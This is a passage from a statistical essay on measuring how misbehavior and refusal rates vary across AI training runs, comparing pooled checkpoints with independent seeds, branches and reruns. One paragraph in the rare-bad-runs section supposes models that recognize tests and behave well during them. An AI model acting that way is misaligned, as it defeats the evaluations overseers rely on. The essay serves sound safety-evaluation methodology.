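Run effects and fluctuations both have mean zero and are independent of each other. Let c be the average correlation between fluctuations over all pairs of the n pooled checkpoints from the same run. This correlation is higher when fluctuations fade more slowly.

At the end of training, m is the same for every run, so the weight-level variance is A + U. A developer who wants to know how much the next run's misbehavior rate might differ from this one's needs both terms.

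### Why the run effect cancels

The sample variance of any set of numbers equals half the squared difference between two of them, averaged over all pairs. With no trend, the difference between checkpoints s and t of one run is

(m + a_r + u_rs) − (m + a_r + u_rt) = u_rs − u_rt.

The run effect has dropped out. The remaining difference has variance 2U × (1 − the correlation between the two fluctuations). Halving this and averaging over all pairs gives

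expected pooled variance = U(1 − c).

The pooled variance is therefore smaller than A + U. It omits A, and it underestimates U because neighboring checkpoints fluctuate together. Adding checkpoints from the same run can't recover A, because they all share the same run effect. Two recipes with the same within-run fluctuations would have the same pooled variance, even if one recipe's runs all settled at one level and the other's settled far apart.

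People who take repeated instrument readings have the same problem estimating U. *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* (Zięba, 2010) shows that the usual formula underestimates the variance when readings are positively correlated, and derives a correction equivalent to dividing by 1 − c. The correction is unbiased only if the analyst already knows the autocorrelation, and even then it recovers U, not A. U is enough for studying the noise of one instrument, but a developer asking about new runs needs A, which corresponds to how much instruments from the same factory differ.

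### A worked example

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 percentage points for run effects and 2 points for fluctuations, so A is 9 and U is 4. The true standard deviation across finished models is then √13, or about 3.6 points. Suppose also that there is no trend, and that the correlation between checkpoints' fluctuations is 0.9 for neighbors and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step.

A developer pools 20 checkpoints from one run, which form 190 pairs. The 19 pairs of neighboring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, the 18 pairs two steps apart have a correlation of 0.81, and so on down to the single pair 19 steps apart, with 0.14. The average correlation across all pairs, c, is about 0.53.

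| | Pooling 20 checkpoints | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across finished models | 1.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Standard error of the mean, as an estimate of the recipe's average | 0.31 points | 3.35 points |

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 4 × (1 − 0.53), or about 1.4 points. Individual runs would vary around this figure, but if the fluctuations follow a bell curve, few would exceed about 2.5 points.

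The error in the second row is worse. The developer divides 1.4 by √20 and gets 0.31, as if the checkpoints were 20 separate runs. The mean of the checkpoints includes the full run effect, so its variance is 9 from the run effect plus about 2.2 from the average fluctuation, or about 11.2. The true standard error is therefore about 3.3, nearly 11 times the one the developer reports. A 95% interval computed the developer's way would contain the recipe's average for only about one run in seven.

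Averaging the 20 checkpoints slightly improves the estimate of the recipe's average, reducing the standard error from 3.6 points for the last checkpoint alone to 3.35. Averaging the finished models of two separate runs would reduce it to 2.55.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, measured how far a single run's score can be from the average across runs. They trained networks on 10 to 2,000 examples to predict numerical quantities, repeating each training run 50 times. In the worst case, a single run's score came within 10% of the 50-run average only 5.9% of the time. Each repetition also used a new sample of training data, so changing only the seed would probably cause less variation. For some methods, the variance between runs peaked at an intermediate amount of training data instead of falling steadily as the data increased. Developers therefore shouldn't assume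 that A is small for a large model just because it was small for a smaller one.

### Effective sample size

The average of n fluctuations has variance U × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n. With independent fluctuations it would be U divided by their number, so the effective sample size, the number of independent checkpoints that would give the same precision, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

This equals n when c is 0, and falls to 1 when c is 1, however many checkpoints the developer saved. In the example it is 20 / 11.1, or about 1.8, so the 20 checkpoints give an estimate of this run's own long-term level about as precise as two independent readings would.

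Saving checkpoints more often barely increases the effective sample size. If the developer had saved ten times as many over the same stretch of training, it would still be 1.8, because checkpoints saved closer together are more alike. Zięba finds the same limit when a continuous signal is sampled over a fixed measurement time, where the effective number of observations levels off as sampling becomes more frequent. A run ten times as long, with the original spacing, would raise the effective sample size to about 11.

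Analysts often use the shortcut n × (1 − r) / (1 + r) for series of this kind, where r is the correlation between neighboring checkpoints. It works when correlations fade within a small part of the series. For the run ten times as long, it gives 10.5, which is close to the full formula's result. For the original 20 checkpoints, it gives 1.05 instead of 1.8, so the full formula is better for short series.

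These figures apply only to estimates of the run's own underlying misbehavior rate, which is the right target for a developer who wants to smooth out temporary fluctuations in one model's training. The effective sample size is even smaller for estimating the average rate across runs of the same recipe, because the checkpoints also share their run's deviation from that average.

### Intraclass correlation

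Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview people in groups. Visiting 50 households in one village is cheaper than visiting 50 scattered across a country, but neighbors tend to resemble one another, so the 50 interviews carry less information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients*, a study of clinics, gives the definition

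ρ = b / (b + w),

where b is the variance between groups and w is the variance within them.

For checkpoints, the groups are runs. Two checkpoints of the same run share the run effect and, on average, a fraction c of the fluctuation variance. This makes b equal to A + cU and w equal to U(1 − c), so

ρ = (A + cU) / (A + U).

Pooling measures the within-group variance w, so without a trend or measurement noise, the expected pooled variance is 1 − ρ times the weight-level variance. In the example, ρ is 0.86, so pooling captures about 14% of that variance.

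Analysts can easily confuse c with ρ. Because c describes how a run moves around its own level, they can estimate it, though poorly, from a single long run, whereas estimating ρ takes several runs.

Replacing c with ρ gives the effective sample size for estimating the recipe's average. For the 20 checkpoints it is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.86), or about 1.16 finished models. Even an endless run without a trend could not raise it above (A + U) / A, which is 1.44, because the developer would learn that run's level perfectly but still have only one run effect.

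Survey statisticians call the denominator, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the design effect. It is the factor by which grouping raises the variance of an average. Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, studied it in eight surveys from five countries. In one illustration, groups of 50 people with an intraclass correlation of 0.10 have a design effect of 5.9, so 5,900 interviews estimate an average about as precisely as 1,000 independent ones. In the foreword, the statistician Maurice Kendall says to expect values of ρ between 0 and 0.2 in practice. The checkpoints in the example, with a ρ of 0.86, are far more alike than neighbors in a typical survey, and their design effect is about 17.

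Kish originally proposed a more general version of the formula, which also allows for unequal weights, on intuitive grounds. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) later derived it from an explicit model in which any two members of a group have the same correlation. Checkpoints don't fit that model, because neighbors are more alike than distant checkpoints. The mismatch doesn't matter for a simple average, because its variance depends only on the average correlation across pairs.

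Kish and colleagues recommended carrying ρ, rather than the design effect, from one survey to another, because the design effect changes with group size. A researcher could similarly estimate ρ from a public suite with several seeds and apply it to a developer's single run, if the checkpoints were similarly spaced. But within a single survey, ρ varied by factors of 100 between questions, so a value measured for refusals might be badly wrong for deception, even in the same models.

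### When pooling overstates the spread

The result so far assumes a flat trend and perfectly measured rates. Without those assumptions, the pooled variance gains two terms:

expected pooled variance = U(1 − c) + T + N.

T is the sample variance of the trend values m(t) at the pooled checkpoints. N is the average sampling noise, which for a checkpoint with rate p is about p(1 − p) divided by its number of episodes. Comparing the sum with A + U gives the condition for understatement. Pooling understates the weight-level variance if

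T + N < A + cU,

and overstates it if the inequality points the other way.

A steep trend in the misbehavior rate during training can easily make pooling overstate the variance rather than understate it. Suppose the rate falls evenly from 20% to 2% over 20 checkpoints, and every run follows the same path. All the finished models then have a rate of 2%, so the weight-level variance is zero, but the standard deviation of the pooled checkpoints is about 5.6 percentage points.

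The next table adds an even decline to the worked example, in which the true standard deviation is always 3.6 points.

| Total decline over the 20 checkpoints | Pooled standard deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 points |
| 5 points | 2.1 points |
| 10.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 18 points | 5.8 points |

In the third row, pooling gives the right answer only because the trend happens to add as much variance as the cancelled run effect and the shared fluctuations remove. Pooling would give the wrong answer for a recipe with a steeper or flatter trend, so a developer who checked it against repeated runs of only one recipe, and found that the two spreads matched, might wrongly conclude that checkpoints are a good substitute for independent models.

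If the developer removes the trend by fitting a straight line to the 20 checkpoints and pooling the deviations from it, the estimate understates the spread again. The expected standard deviation falls to about 1.1 points, which is less than the 1.4 points expected without any trend, because fitting the line also removes some of the slow fluctuations.

Sampling noise has a similar effect when the developer doesn't subtract it. Suppose the average rate in the worked example is 10% and there is no trend. With 50 episodes per checkpoint, noise alone has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the pooled figure is about 4.5, above the 3.6 points the developer wanted. With 1,000 episodes, the pooled figure is about 1.7, which is closer to the 1.4 points of true within-run variation and further from 3.6. The closer agreement at small sample sizes comes from noise, so it doesn't support pooling.

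The size of the fluctuations also matters, because U in the weight-level variance refers to the end of training. Suppose the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 6 points in the first half of a run and 2 points in the second, and are uncorrelated. Pooling the whole run would give a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, while the standard deviation across finished models would still be 3.6. Using only late checkpoints avoids this, but their fluctuations are also likely to be the most alike.

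It is therefore safe to say that pooling understates the spread when the developer has removed the trend and the sampling noise, and when fluctuations in the pooled checkpoints are no larger than at the end of the run. Under these conditions, pooling gives the right variance on average only if A + cU is zero, which in practice means that runs have no lasting differences and fluctuations are uncorrelated. The estimate could exceed the true variance only if fluctuations tended to reverse from one checkpoint to the next, making c negative, and run effects were too small to offset this.

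### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, used the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they were separate experiments. Hurlbert examined 176 ecological experiments and found it in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. The problem has persisted in biology, where more than half of published experiments in some fields have it, according to Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*.

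One of Hurlbert's examples concerns how fast maple leaves rot at a depth of one meter in a lake. A researcher places eight bags of leaves together at one spot and measures the decay after a month. The eight measurements give a good average for that spot, but they are a weak basis for a claim about the lake because they don't show how the rate varies from place to place at that depth. Pooled checkpoints have the same limitation, since they give detailed data on one run but don't measure the variation between runs.

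Hurlbert also described temporal pseudoreplication, in which a researcher measures one plot or pond on several dates and treats the dates as independent repetitions. The use of checkpoints resembles this version more closely. Hurlbert objected to counting the dates as separate plots, not to measuring the same plot repeatedly, which can be proper.

The right thing to count is the experimental unit, which *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines as the smallest entity to which a researcher can independently assign a treatment. The paper distinguishes this from the unit on which the researcher takes measurements. In a comparison of training recipes, the recipe is the treatment. A developer can assign a recipe to a run, but can't assign different complete recipes to two checkpoints from the same run. The run is therefore the experimental unit, and the checkpoint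 is only a unit of measurement.

Pseudoreplication is especially harmful when a developer compares two training recipes. Hurlbert imagined a field divided into halves with slightly different densities of beetles, 52 and 50 per square meter. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that doesn't affect beetles. With three samples from each half, a standard test at the 5% level wrongly reports an effect 6% of the time. That rises to 42% with 100 samples and 88% with 300. More samples make the test better at detecting the original difference between the halves, which the researcher then attributes to the herbicide.

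The same happens with the numbers in the worked example. Suppose two recipes are equally safe, and a developer trains each once and compares 20 checkpoints from one run with 20 from the other. A test that treats the checkpoints as independent would produce a significant result about 85% of the time. Saving checkpoints ten times as often would raise this to about 96%. The two runs would really differ, but not because one recipe is safer than the other.

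For such tests, Hurlbert advises reducing each experimental unit to one number, such as the average of its measurements. A developer with one run of each recipe would then have only two numbers and couldn't test the difference between them, which accurately reflects how limited the evidence is.

A single run can still be informative. Hurlbert accepted that experiments on whole lakes or watersheds often can't be repeated, and he praised several unrepeated ones for demonstrating large effects convincingly without formal tests. The researchers presented their measurements plainly and let readers judge. A developer who can afford only one run could do the same by plotting the misbehavior rate at each checkpoint and labeling the spread as variation within that run. Hurlbert also suggested reporting standard deviations instead of standard errors in such cases, because readers may easily mistake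 a standard error for the uncertainty of the treatment's effect.

The case against pooling checkpoints follows from the variance calculation and doesn't depend on calling the problem pseudoreplication. Schank disputes that concept in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, arguing that concern about it rests on misunderstandings of statistical independence and hypothesis testing. To defend pooling, a critic would have to show either that run effects are negligible or that the developer is asking about something else.

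The second reply is sometimes correct. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* discusses an experiment that measures each mouse several times, where ignoring the resemblance between those measurements can produce false positives if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about more than the one mouse. If a developer only wants to know the average rate over one run, the run effect is part of what they are measuring, not an error. They would still have to allow for autocorrelation by using the effective sample size of 1.8 instead of 20.

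### Rare bad runs

A developer may care less about ordinary variation than about the chance that a run produces a badly behaved model. Suppose the developer tests 60 checkpoints of one run and none is bad. Solving the earlier equation, (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, gives the 95% upper bound on q, the chance of a bad run, after n clean independent runs:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any recipe with a larger share of bad runs would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time.

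| Evidence | Independent runs counted | 95% upper bound on the chance of a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 60 clean checkpoints of one run, counted as runs | 60 | 4.9% |
| The same checkpoints, counted as one run | 1 | 95% |
| Clean finished models from ten runs | 10 | 26% |

Doctors use an approximation called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without the complication, the upper bound is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. For 60 operations, this gives 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

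Manufacturers use the same formula to decide how many items to test. In the standard example, given by the trade magazine Quality Digest, testing 59 items without a failure gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of production is good. That calculation works because each item is a separate product of the process. A developer would need 59 clean runs, not 59 checkpoints of one run, to reach the same standard for a training recipe.

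For a single clean run, the bound always equals the chosen confidence level, so it is 95% at 95% confidence and 80% at 80% confidence. The 95% bound shows only that one clean run, without other information, is too little evidence to rule out that 95% of runs turn out badly. It is not an estimate, and it gives developers no reason to believe that the share is that high.

The 60 checkpoints count as only one run if runs are either good or bad from the first pooled checkpoint to the last. If checkpoints within a run can differ, they may count for slightly more. In the earlier example, an endless run was equivalent to 1.44 models, and using that figure as a rough guide would lower the bound from 95% to about 87%. That figure overstates how much the checkpoints count, and it may not apply to rare failures, which could persist within a run more strongly than ordinary variation does.

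Other information can justify a lower estimate. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for q that represents what they already know, and updates it with the data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that priors based on real information are especially valuable when no failures have occurred, because priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting estimates. After one clean run, a prior that treats all values of q as equally likely gives an average estimate of 33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 25%.

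Suppose the developer has good reason to think that about one comparable run in 100 turns out badly, and gives this belief the weight of 100 earlier runs. One clean run lowers the estimate only from 1% to 0.99%. Counting 60 checkpoints as 60 clean runs would lower it to about 0.6%, but the evidence doesn't support that further drop. The 0.99% estimate comes almost entirely from the earlier runs, so its quality depends on how comparable they are.

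All these bounds also assume that testing detects every bad model. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the methods of detection were before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. If tests detect a bad model with probability d, the calculation limits only q × d, the chance that a run is bad and the tests detect it. The bound on q is the original bound divided by d. With ten clean runs and tests that detect half of all bad models, the bound rises from 26% to 52%. If the tests detect fewer than about 26% of bad models, ten clean runs do not limit q.

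Detection can fail because misbehavior is rare. A model that misbehaves in one episode in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 episodes in an independent sample. Running more episodes fixes this, as long as the tests can provoke the behavior. But if bad models recognize tests and behave well during them, d may be close to zero, and neither more episodes nor more clean runs would help.

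## The case for late checkpoints as a cheap stand-in

The best evidence for using checkpoints comes from research on capability benchmarks. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues found that the benchmarks whose scores vary most across the last checkpoints of a run also tend to vary most across seeds. A developer can therefore learn from a single run which scores are noisy. To estimate how large the spread across runs is, the developer would also need to calibrate the checkpoint spread against repeated runs, which no published study appears to have done for a safety behavior.

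### Four measures of noise

Heineman and colleagues evaluated about 3,200 checkpoints from their 20 repeated runs, described earlier, and compared four measures for each benchmark:

- initialization noise, the standard deviation across the runs with different starting weights;
- data-order noise, the standard deviation across the runs with different data orders;
- total variation, the average absolute change between neighboring checkpoints over a whole run, minus the average improvement;
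- late-checkpoint noise, the standard deviation over the last checkpoints of one run.

They divided standard deviations by the average score to compare benchmarks with very different scores. Late-checkpoint noise then correlated closely with the other three measures. R², the share of the variation between benchmarks that a straight-line fit explains, was 0.82 for initialization noise, 0.86 for data-order noise and 0.95 for total variation.

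Heineman and colleagues rely on late checkpoints because repeating runs to measure noise takes a lot of compute. Their 20 runs took about 23,000 GPU-hours, and larger models need far more. Chang and colleagues estimate that each of the ten 7-billion-parameter runs in Madaan and colleagues' study took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

The measure works well for choosing benchmarks and making better use of their scores, which is its intended purpose. For example, Heineman and colleagues tested how often small models ranked two sets of training data in the same order as larger models did. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised the rate of agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average score across 30 tasks.

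### Why the same benchmarks are noisy in both ways

Part of the explanation probably lies in the benchmarks themselves. Suppose a benchmark has N questions, and a share qᵢ of runs answer question i correctly, independently of the other questions. The variance of the score across runs is then

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / N².

The noise between runs is large when the benchmark has few questions or many borderline ones, which some runs get right and others get wrong. Answers to borderline questions are also the most likely to change between two checkpoints of one run, so noise between checkpoints rises along with noise between runs.

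*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) supports this account for image classifiers. It reports that assuming independent errors accurately predicts the variance between runs when networks train to convergence. Madaan and colleagues' results also fit. Across ten runs, the standard deviation was 2.04 points on COPA, a reasoning test with 100 questions, and 0.12 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000.

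### What the correlation leaves open

Across benchmarks, the spread across late checkpoints can correlate highly with the spread across seeds without being equal to it. If the seed spread were exactly three times the late-checkpoint spread on every benchmark, R² would be 1, but a developer who used one in place of the other would be wrong by a factor of three.

An R² of 0.82 also allows large errors on any one benchmark, because noise varies widely between benchmarks. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, Heineman and colleagues report late-checkpoint noise ranging from 0.4% of the average score on PIQA to 54% on a set of 500 math problems. Suppose noise levels typically differ from the middle of the range by a factor of four, roughly as they do there, and an analyst fits the line on a logarithmic scale. At an R² of 0.82, the line's prediction for a single benchmark would still typically be off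 by a factor of about 1.8.

The way Heineman and colleagues computed seed noise complicates the comparison further. They averaged each run's score over its last 20 checkpoints before taking the standard deviation across runs. In the notation of the previous section, where A is the variance of lasting run effects, U the variance of temporary fluctuations and c their average correlation within a run, the two measures estimate different quantities (leaving out any trend):

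- seed variance after averaging n checkpoints: A + U × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n;
- late-checkpoint variance: U(1 − c).

Neither quantity equals A + U, the variance across finished models, because averaging removes much of the temporary fluctuation from the first and the run effect cancels out of the second.

Averaging could produce a perfect correlation even if runs had no lasting differences. If A and c are both zero, the seed variance after averaging 20 checkpoints is U/20. The seed standard deviation is then 22% of the late-checkpoint standard deviation on every benchmark, so R² would be 1. Some of the reported correlation may therefore come from checkpoint noise that the averaging did not remove. An analyst could check this by computing the spread across seeds from only the last checkpoint of each run.

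### How many checkpoints to use

Heineman and colleagues also suggest how many late checkpoints to evaluate, assuming that the checkpoints' scores are independent and normally distributed. They look for the smallest number that gives at least a 95% chance that the estimated standard deviation is less than twice the true one. They arrive at nine, but two checkpoints already satisfy their inequality, with a probability of 95.4%. The criterion is loose, since even an estimate close to zero would pass.

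Their empirical check uses a tighter limit of 20%. They took 30 late checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, drew subsets of 20, and found that the subsets usually gave nearly the same standard deviation as all 30. But each subset contains two thirds of the checkpoints, so its standard deviation has to resemble that of the full set. With 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the chance that the sample standard deviation falls within 20% of the true value is only about 78%. Autocorrelation between checkpoints would lower that chance further.

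Scores are not always close to normally distributed either. On MMLU, 17% of five-checkpoint subsets had a standard deviation more than twice that of all 30 checkpoints. That is also the chance that a random subset of five includes one particular checkpoint, so a single outlying score probably accounts for most of the spread. A developer should plot the scores before summarizing them as a standard deviation.

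### The calibration ratio

A developer can still use the link between the two spreads by measuring their ratio in a public suite with repeated runs:

calibration ratio = standard deviation across finished models / late-checkpoint standard deviation.

A developer can estimate the spread across runs of a new recipe by multiplying the late-checkpoint spread of one run by the ratio. In the previous section's worked example, the spread was 3.6 points across runs and 1.4 points across late checkpoints, a ratio of about 2.6. If the developer's run had a late-checkpoint spread of 1 point, the estimate would be 2.6 points. With ten seeds in the public suite, uncertainty in the suite's spread across runs would alone give a range of about 1.8 to 4.7 points.

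The analyst has to use the same number of checkpoints from the same final share of training for both runs, and correct for sampling noise and remove trends in the same way. A suite with several seeds allows a better way to remove a shared trend: subtracting the average across seeds at each checkpoint, as *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) does to estimate benchmark noise from eight PolyPythias runs. But a developer with one run can't do this, so the calibration should use a method that works on a single run.

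*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) separates between-seed variance from within-run variance for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. It used three seeds, and it cautions that its estimates are imprecise and that its within-run variance includes real improvement during training. That improvement makes the ratio of between-seed to within-run variance too small by inflating the denominator.

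For language models, Heineman and colleagues report correlations but not ratios. Other researchers could calculate the ratios for the same runs from the published evaluation results. Comparing two studies gives a rough idea of how large the ratios are. The table compares the spread across Madaan and colleagues' ten finished models with the spread over the last 30 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, both as percentages of the average score.

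| Benchmark | Across seeds | Across late checkpoints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.16% | 0.25% | 0.6 |
| Social IQA | 1.1% | 0.95% | 1.1 |
| PIQA | 0.50% | 0.43% | 1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 14.7% | 6.3% | 2.3 |

Most of the ratios are fairly close to 1, which gives some support to using checkpoints. With only ten seeds, the estimates are uncertain enough that the first four could all reflect a true ratio of about 1.1. But these are not proper calibration ratios, because Madaan and colleagues trained on 210 billion tokens and OLMo 2's developers on about 4 trillion, with different data. The seed models also solved only 12% of the HumanEval problems, and dividing by such a low average inflates their relative spread.

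Skipping the calibration can be costly when a developer plans an experiment. To detect a difference Δ between two recipes, the standard formula for the number of runs of each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²,

for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, specifies that σ must be the standard deviation across seeds, not across the checkpoints of one run. With its σ of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per recipe. If the late-checkpoint spread were half as large and the developer used that instead, the formula would give four runs, and the real chance of detection would be under 30%.

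### From capability scores to misbehavior

Refusals on different prompts don't seem to vary independently between runs. If they did, the standard deviation of the overall failure rate on Chang and colleagues' 3,212 jailbreak prompts could not exceed 0.9 points, because the variance for one prompt is at most 0.25. The actual figure was 3.44 points. Some models must therefore be more compliant than others across many prompts at once, and averaging over more prompts won't remove that difference.

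This weakens the case for applying the ratio from capability benchmarks to refusals. If a model's general willingness to comply is a lasting feature of its run, it adds to the spread across seeds but not across late checkpoints. The ratio for refusals could then be much larger than 1. It could also be close to 1 if general compliance varies as much late in training as it does across seeds, but nobody has measured this.

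Rare misbehavior also makes relative standard deviations hard to interpret. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of refusal training, avoids them because dividing by an average near zero makes small differences look large. Sampling noise also grows relative to the rate. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of episodes, a test with 10,000 episodes has a standard error of about 32% of that rate. Without a correction, this noise could dominate both spreads and bring their ratio close to 1, whatever the true variation.

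A continuous score might help. On a set of math problems that small models rarely solve, Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with a measure of the probability a model gives to the correct answer. The ratio of signal (the spread between different models) to noise rose from 1.9 to 88.6. A developer could similarly measure the probability a model gives to a harmful answer, but would have to check that this predicts what the model does.

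No calibration ratio works for a bad outcome that affects only a few runs, as in the lottery world. A clean run's late checkpoints show zero spread, and zero times any ratio is zero. A calibration suite of ten seeds would probably miss the outcome too.

Late checkpoints of a base model also can't show behavior that doesn't exist until post-training. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports scores of 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a math test from three training seeds of one post-training method, while repeated testing of a single model typically changed scores by only about 0.6 points. That spread arises after the base model's checkpoints are saved, so they could not reveal it. The refusal results from Lu and colleagues showed that differences between base models can also stay hidden until post-training. Their models were branches of one pretraining run with deliberately different text at the end,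 so ordinary neighboring checkpoints would probably differ less.

A calibration for misbehavior would therefore need late checkpoints and separate runs that had all gone through the same post-training. The closest studies each lack part of this:

- Chang and colleagues measured the spread across full runs, but post-trained only the final checkpoint of each pretraining run.
- *Safety for Whom?* follows refusals over 12 passes through the fine-tuning data, but with only two seeds. At matching points, the seeds differed by up to 2.3 points in unsafe responses and 8 points in refusals of harmless prompts. Two seeds leave the true standard deviation anywhere from under half the observed value to 32 times it.
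- van der Wal and colleagues tracked gender bias across ten seeds and many checkpoints, but did not compare the two spreads, and their models had no post-training.

Chang and colleagues' results provide a related ratio. The standard deviation was 3.44 points across full runs and 2.1 points when only the post-training was repeated, a ratio of about 1.6. If a developer post-trained each late checkpoint with a new seed, post-training alone would contribute those 2.1 points, so the calibration ratio for these models could not be much above 1.6. The developer could get the same 2.1 points by post-training only the final checkpoint several times.

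## Designs between one run and many

A developer who can't afford to repeat a whole training run can repeat part of one, for example by taking copies of a half-trained model and finishing their training separately. Copies that separate later cost less to train but usually reveal less of the weight-level variance.

The law of total variance makes this precise. Let s be everything the copies share when they separate, and let p be the misbehavior rate of a finished model. Then

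Var(p) = E[Var(p | s)] + Var(E[p | s]).

The spread among copies of one model estimates Var(p | s), the variance that arises after the copies separate. It does not measure Var(E[p | s]), the variance from training before that point. Copies that share only the recipe are full reruns, so their spread covers all of Var(p), while copies that share the finished weights have identical true rates.

### What each design varies

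The table lists six designs by what they vary. The costs are for a 7-billion-parameter model trained and tested as in the study by Madaan and colleagues.

| Design | Variance it reveals | Variance it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated episodes of one model | Episode-level | All weight-level variance | 28 GPU-hours per round of tests |
| Late checkpoints of one run | Within-run, late in training | Lasting differences between runs | 28 GPU-hours per checkpoint, plus any post-training |
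| Several post-training seeds on one base model | What post-training adds | Differences between pretraining runs | One post-training pass per model |
| Branches from an intermediate checkpoint | What arises after the branches separate | What training settled before then | The rest of the run for each branch |
| Partial reinitialization | Effects of new starting weights in the replaced layers | Differences in the layers that stay | A short stretch of training per copy |
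| Full reruns | All weight-level variance | Rare outcomes, unless there are many runs | 15,300 GPU-hours per run |

Madaan and colleagues trained each model on 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds each, or about 60 hours. Evaluating a model on 13 benchmarks took eight GPUs 3.5 hours on average. Testing 20 late checkpoints this way would take 560 GPU-hours, less than 4% of the compute for a training run, although long agent tasks could take much more. Repeating training runs takes far less compute with smaller models. Each of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Heineman and colleagues took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs.

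Repeating only the post-training is affordable for many developers, but it would have missed more than half of the within-recipe variance that Chang and colleagues measured. Partial reinitialization means replacing some layers with random weights and training further, as Zhao and colleagues did with 80 copies of a small model. Their further training was too short to restore the original model's test performance. The spread among such copies therefore partly measures how well each one recovered from the reinitialization, a source of variation that normal runs don't have.

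### When branches stop reaching different solutions

A branch continues training from a saved checkpoint with something changed from that point on. To measure random variation, a developer gives each branch a new data order and keeps the rest of the recipe the same. Nine branches that separate after 90% of a run use 0.9 of a run's compute in total. With the original, the developer gets ten finished models for the compute of 1.9 runs.

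The developer also has to save the optimizer's memory, the running averages of past gradients that help determine each update. Liu and colleagues found that a tiny change to this memory altered later updates about as much as a tiny change to the weights. A branch that starts from the weights alone therefore differs from the original run in its optimizer memory as well as its data order.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when branches stop reaching different solutions. They trained an image classifier to some step, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and random image changes. They then mixed the two final sets of weights in 30 proportions and measured the error of each mixture. They counted the two networks as having reached the same solution if the worst mixture's error was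 less than 2 percentage points above the networks' average error.

A small network for reading handwritten digits passed this test even when its copies separated at the start of training. Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 passed once their copies shared the first 1.5% and 3% of training. Two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, needed 16% and 20%. To check whether copies that separated later passed only because they had less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full run's worth of training after they separated. The results barely changed.

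If language models resemble the ImageNet classifiers, branches reach different solutions only when they separate within roughly the first fifth of training. Each branch would then need at least 80% of the compute of a full run, so a developer who wants branches to behave like separate runs would save little by branching.

Later branches can still be useful, because two networks can pass the mixing test yet fail on different inputs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a formula to small language models, and it predicts that copies that separate halfway through training differ about 37% as much as independent runs do. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for a misbehavior rate.

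In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made a small change to one of two identical networks, then trained both on the same batches in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the networks to different solutions, but this sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on. Pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones. However, more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable, so a developer can't assume the latest checkpoint will give the most repeatable results after fine-tuning.

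Sensitivity can also be high well into a run. Liu and colleagues repeated their small-model experiment, described earlier, with three seeds of 5,000 steps each. The checkpoint they rated most sensitive was at step 2,000, 1,500 or 3,500, depending on the seed. For the seed they studied most closely, the two copies disagreed about the most probable next token 27% of the time 1,000 steps after a tiny change at the sensitive checkpoint, compared with only 1–1.5% after a change at a stable checkpoint.

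Those copies trained on identical batches, and Liu and colleagues found that changing the batch order made updates differ much more. The contrast between checkpoints might therefore be smaller for ordinary branches. A developer should still start branches from several checkpoints, because any one could be unusually sensitive or stable.

### Branches that match and then diverge

Branches can also behave alike after one stage of post-training and differently after the next. Lu and colleagues started six branches from a checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. Each branch trained on 500 million more tokens from a single source:

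- ordinary web text;
- web text with a different filter;
- writing about norms and how AI models should behave;
- safety text, with harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and critiques;
- mathematical web text;
- synthetic educational text.

Lu and colleagues then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusal examples, and the same preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. They repeated both steps with three seeds and tested refusal on three sets of harmful requests.

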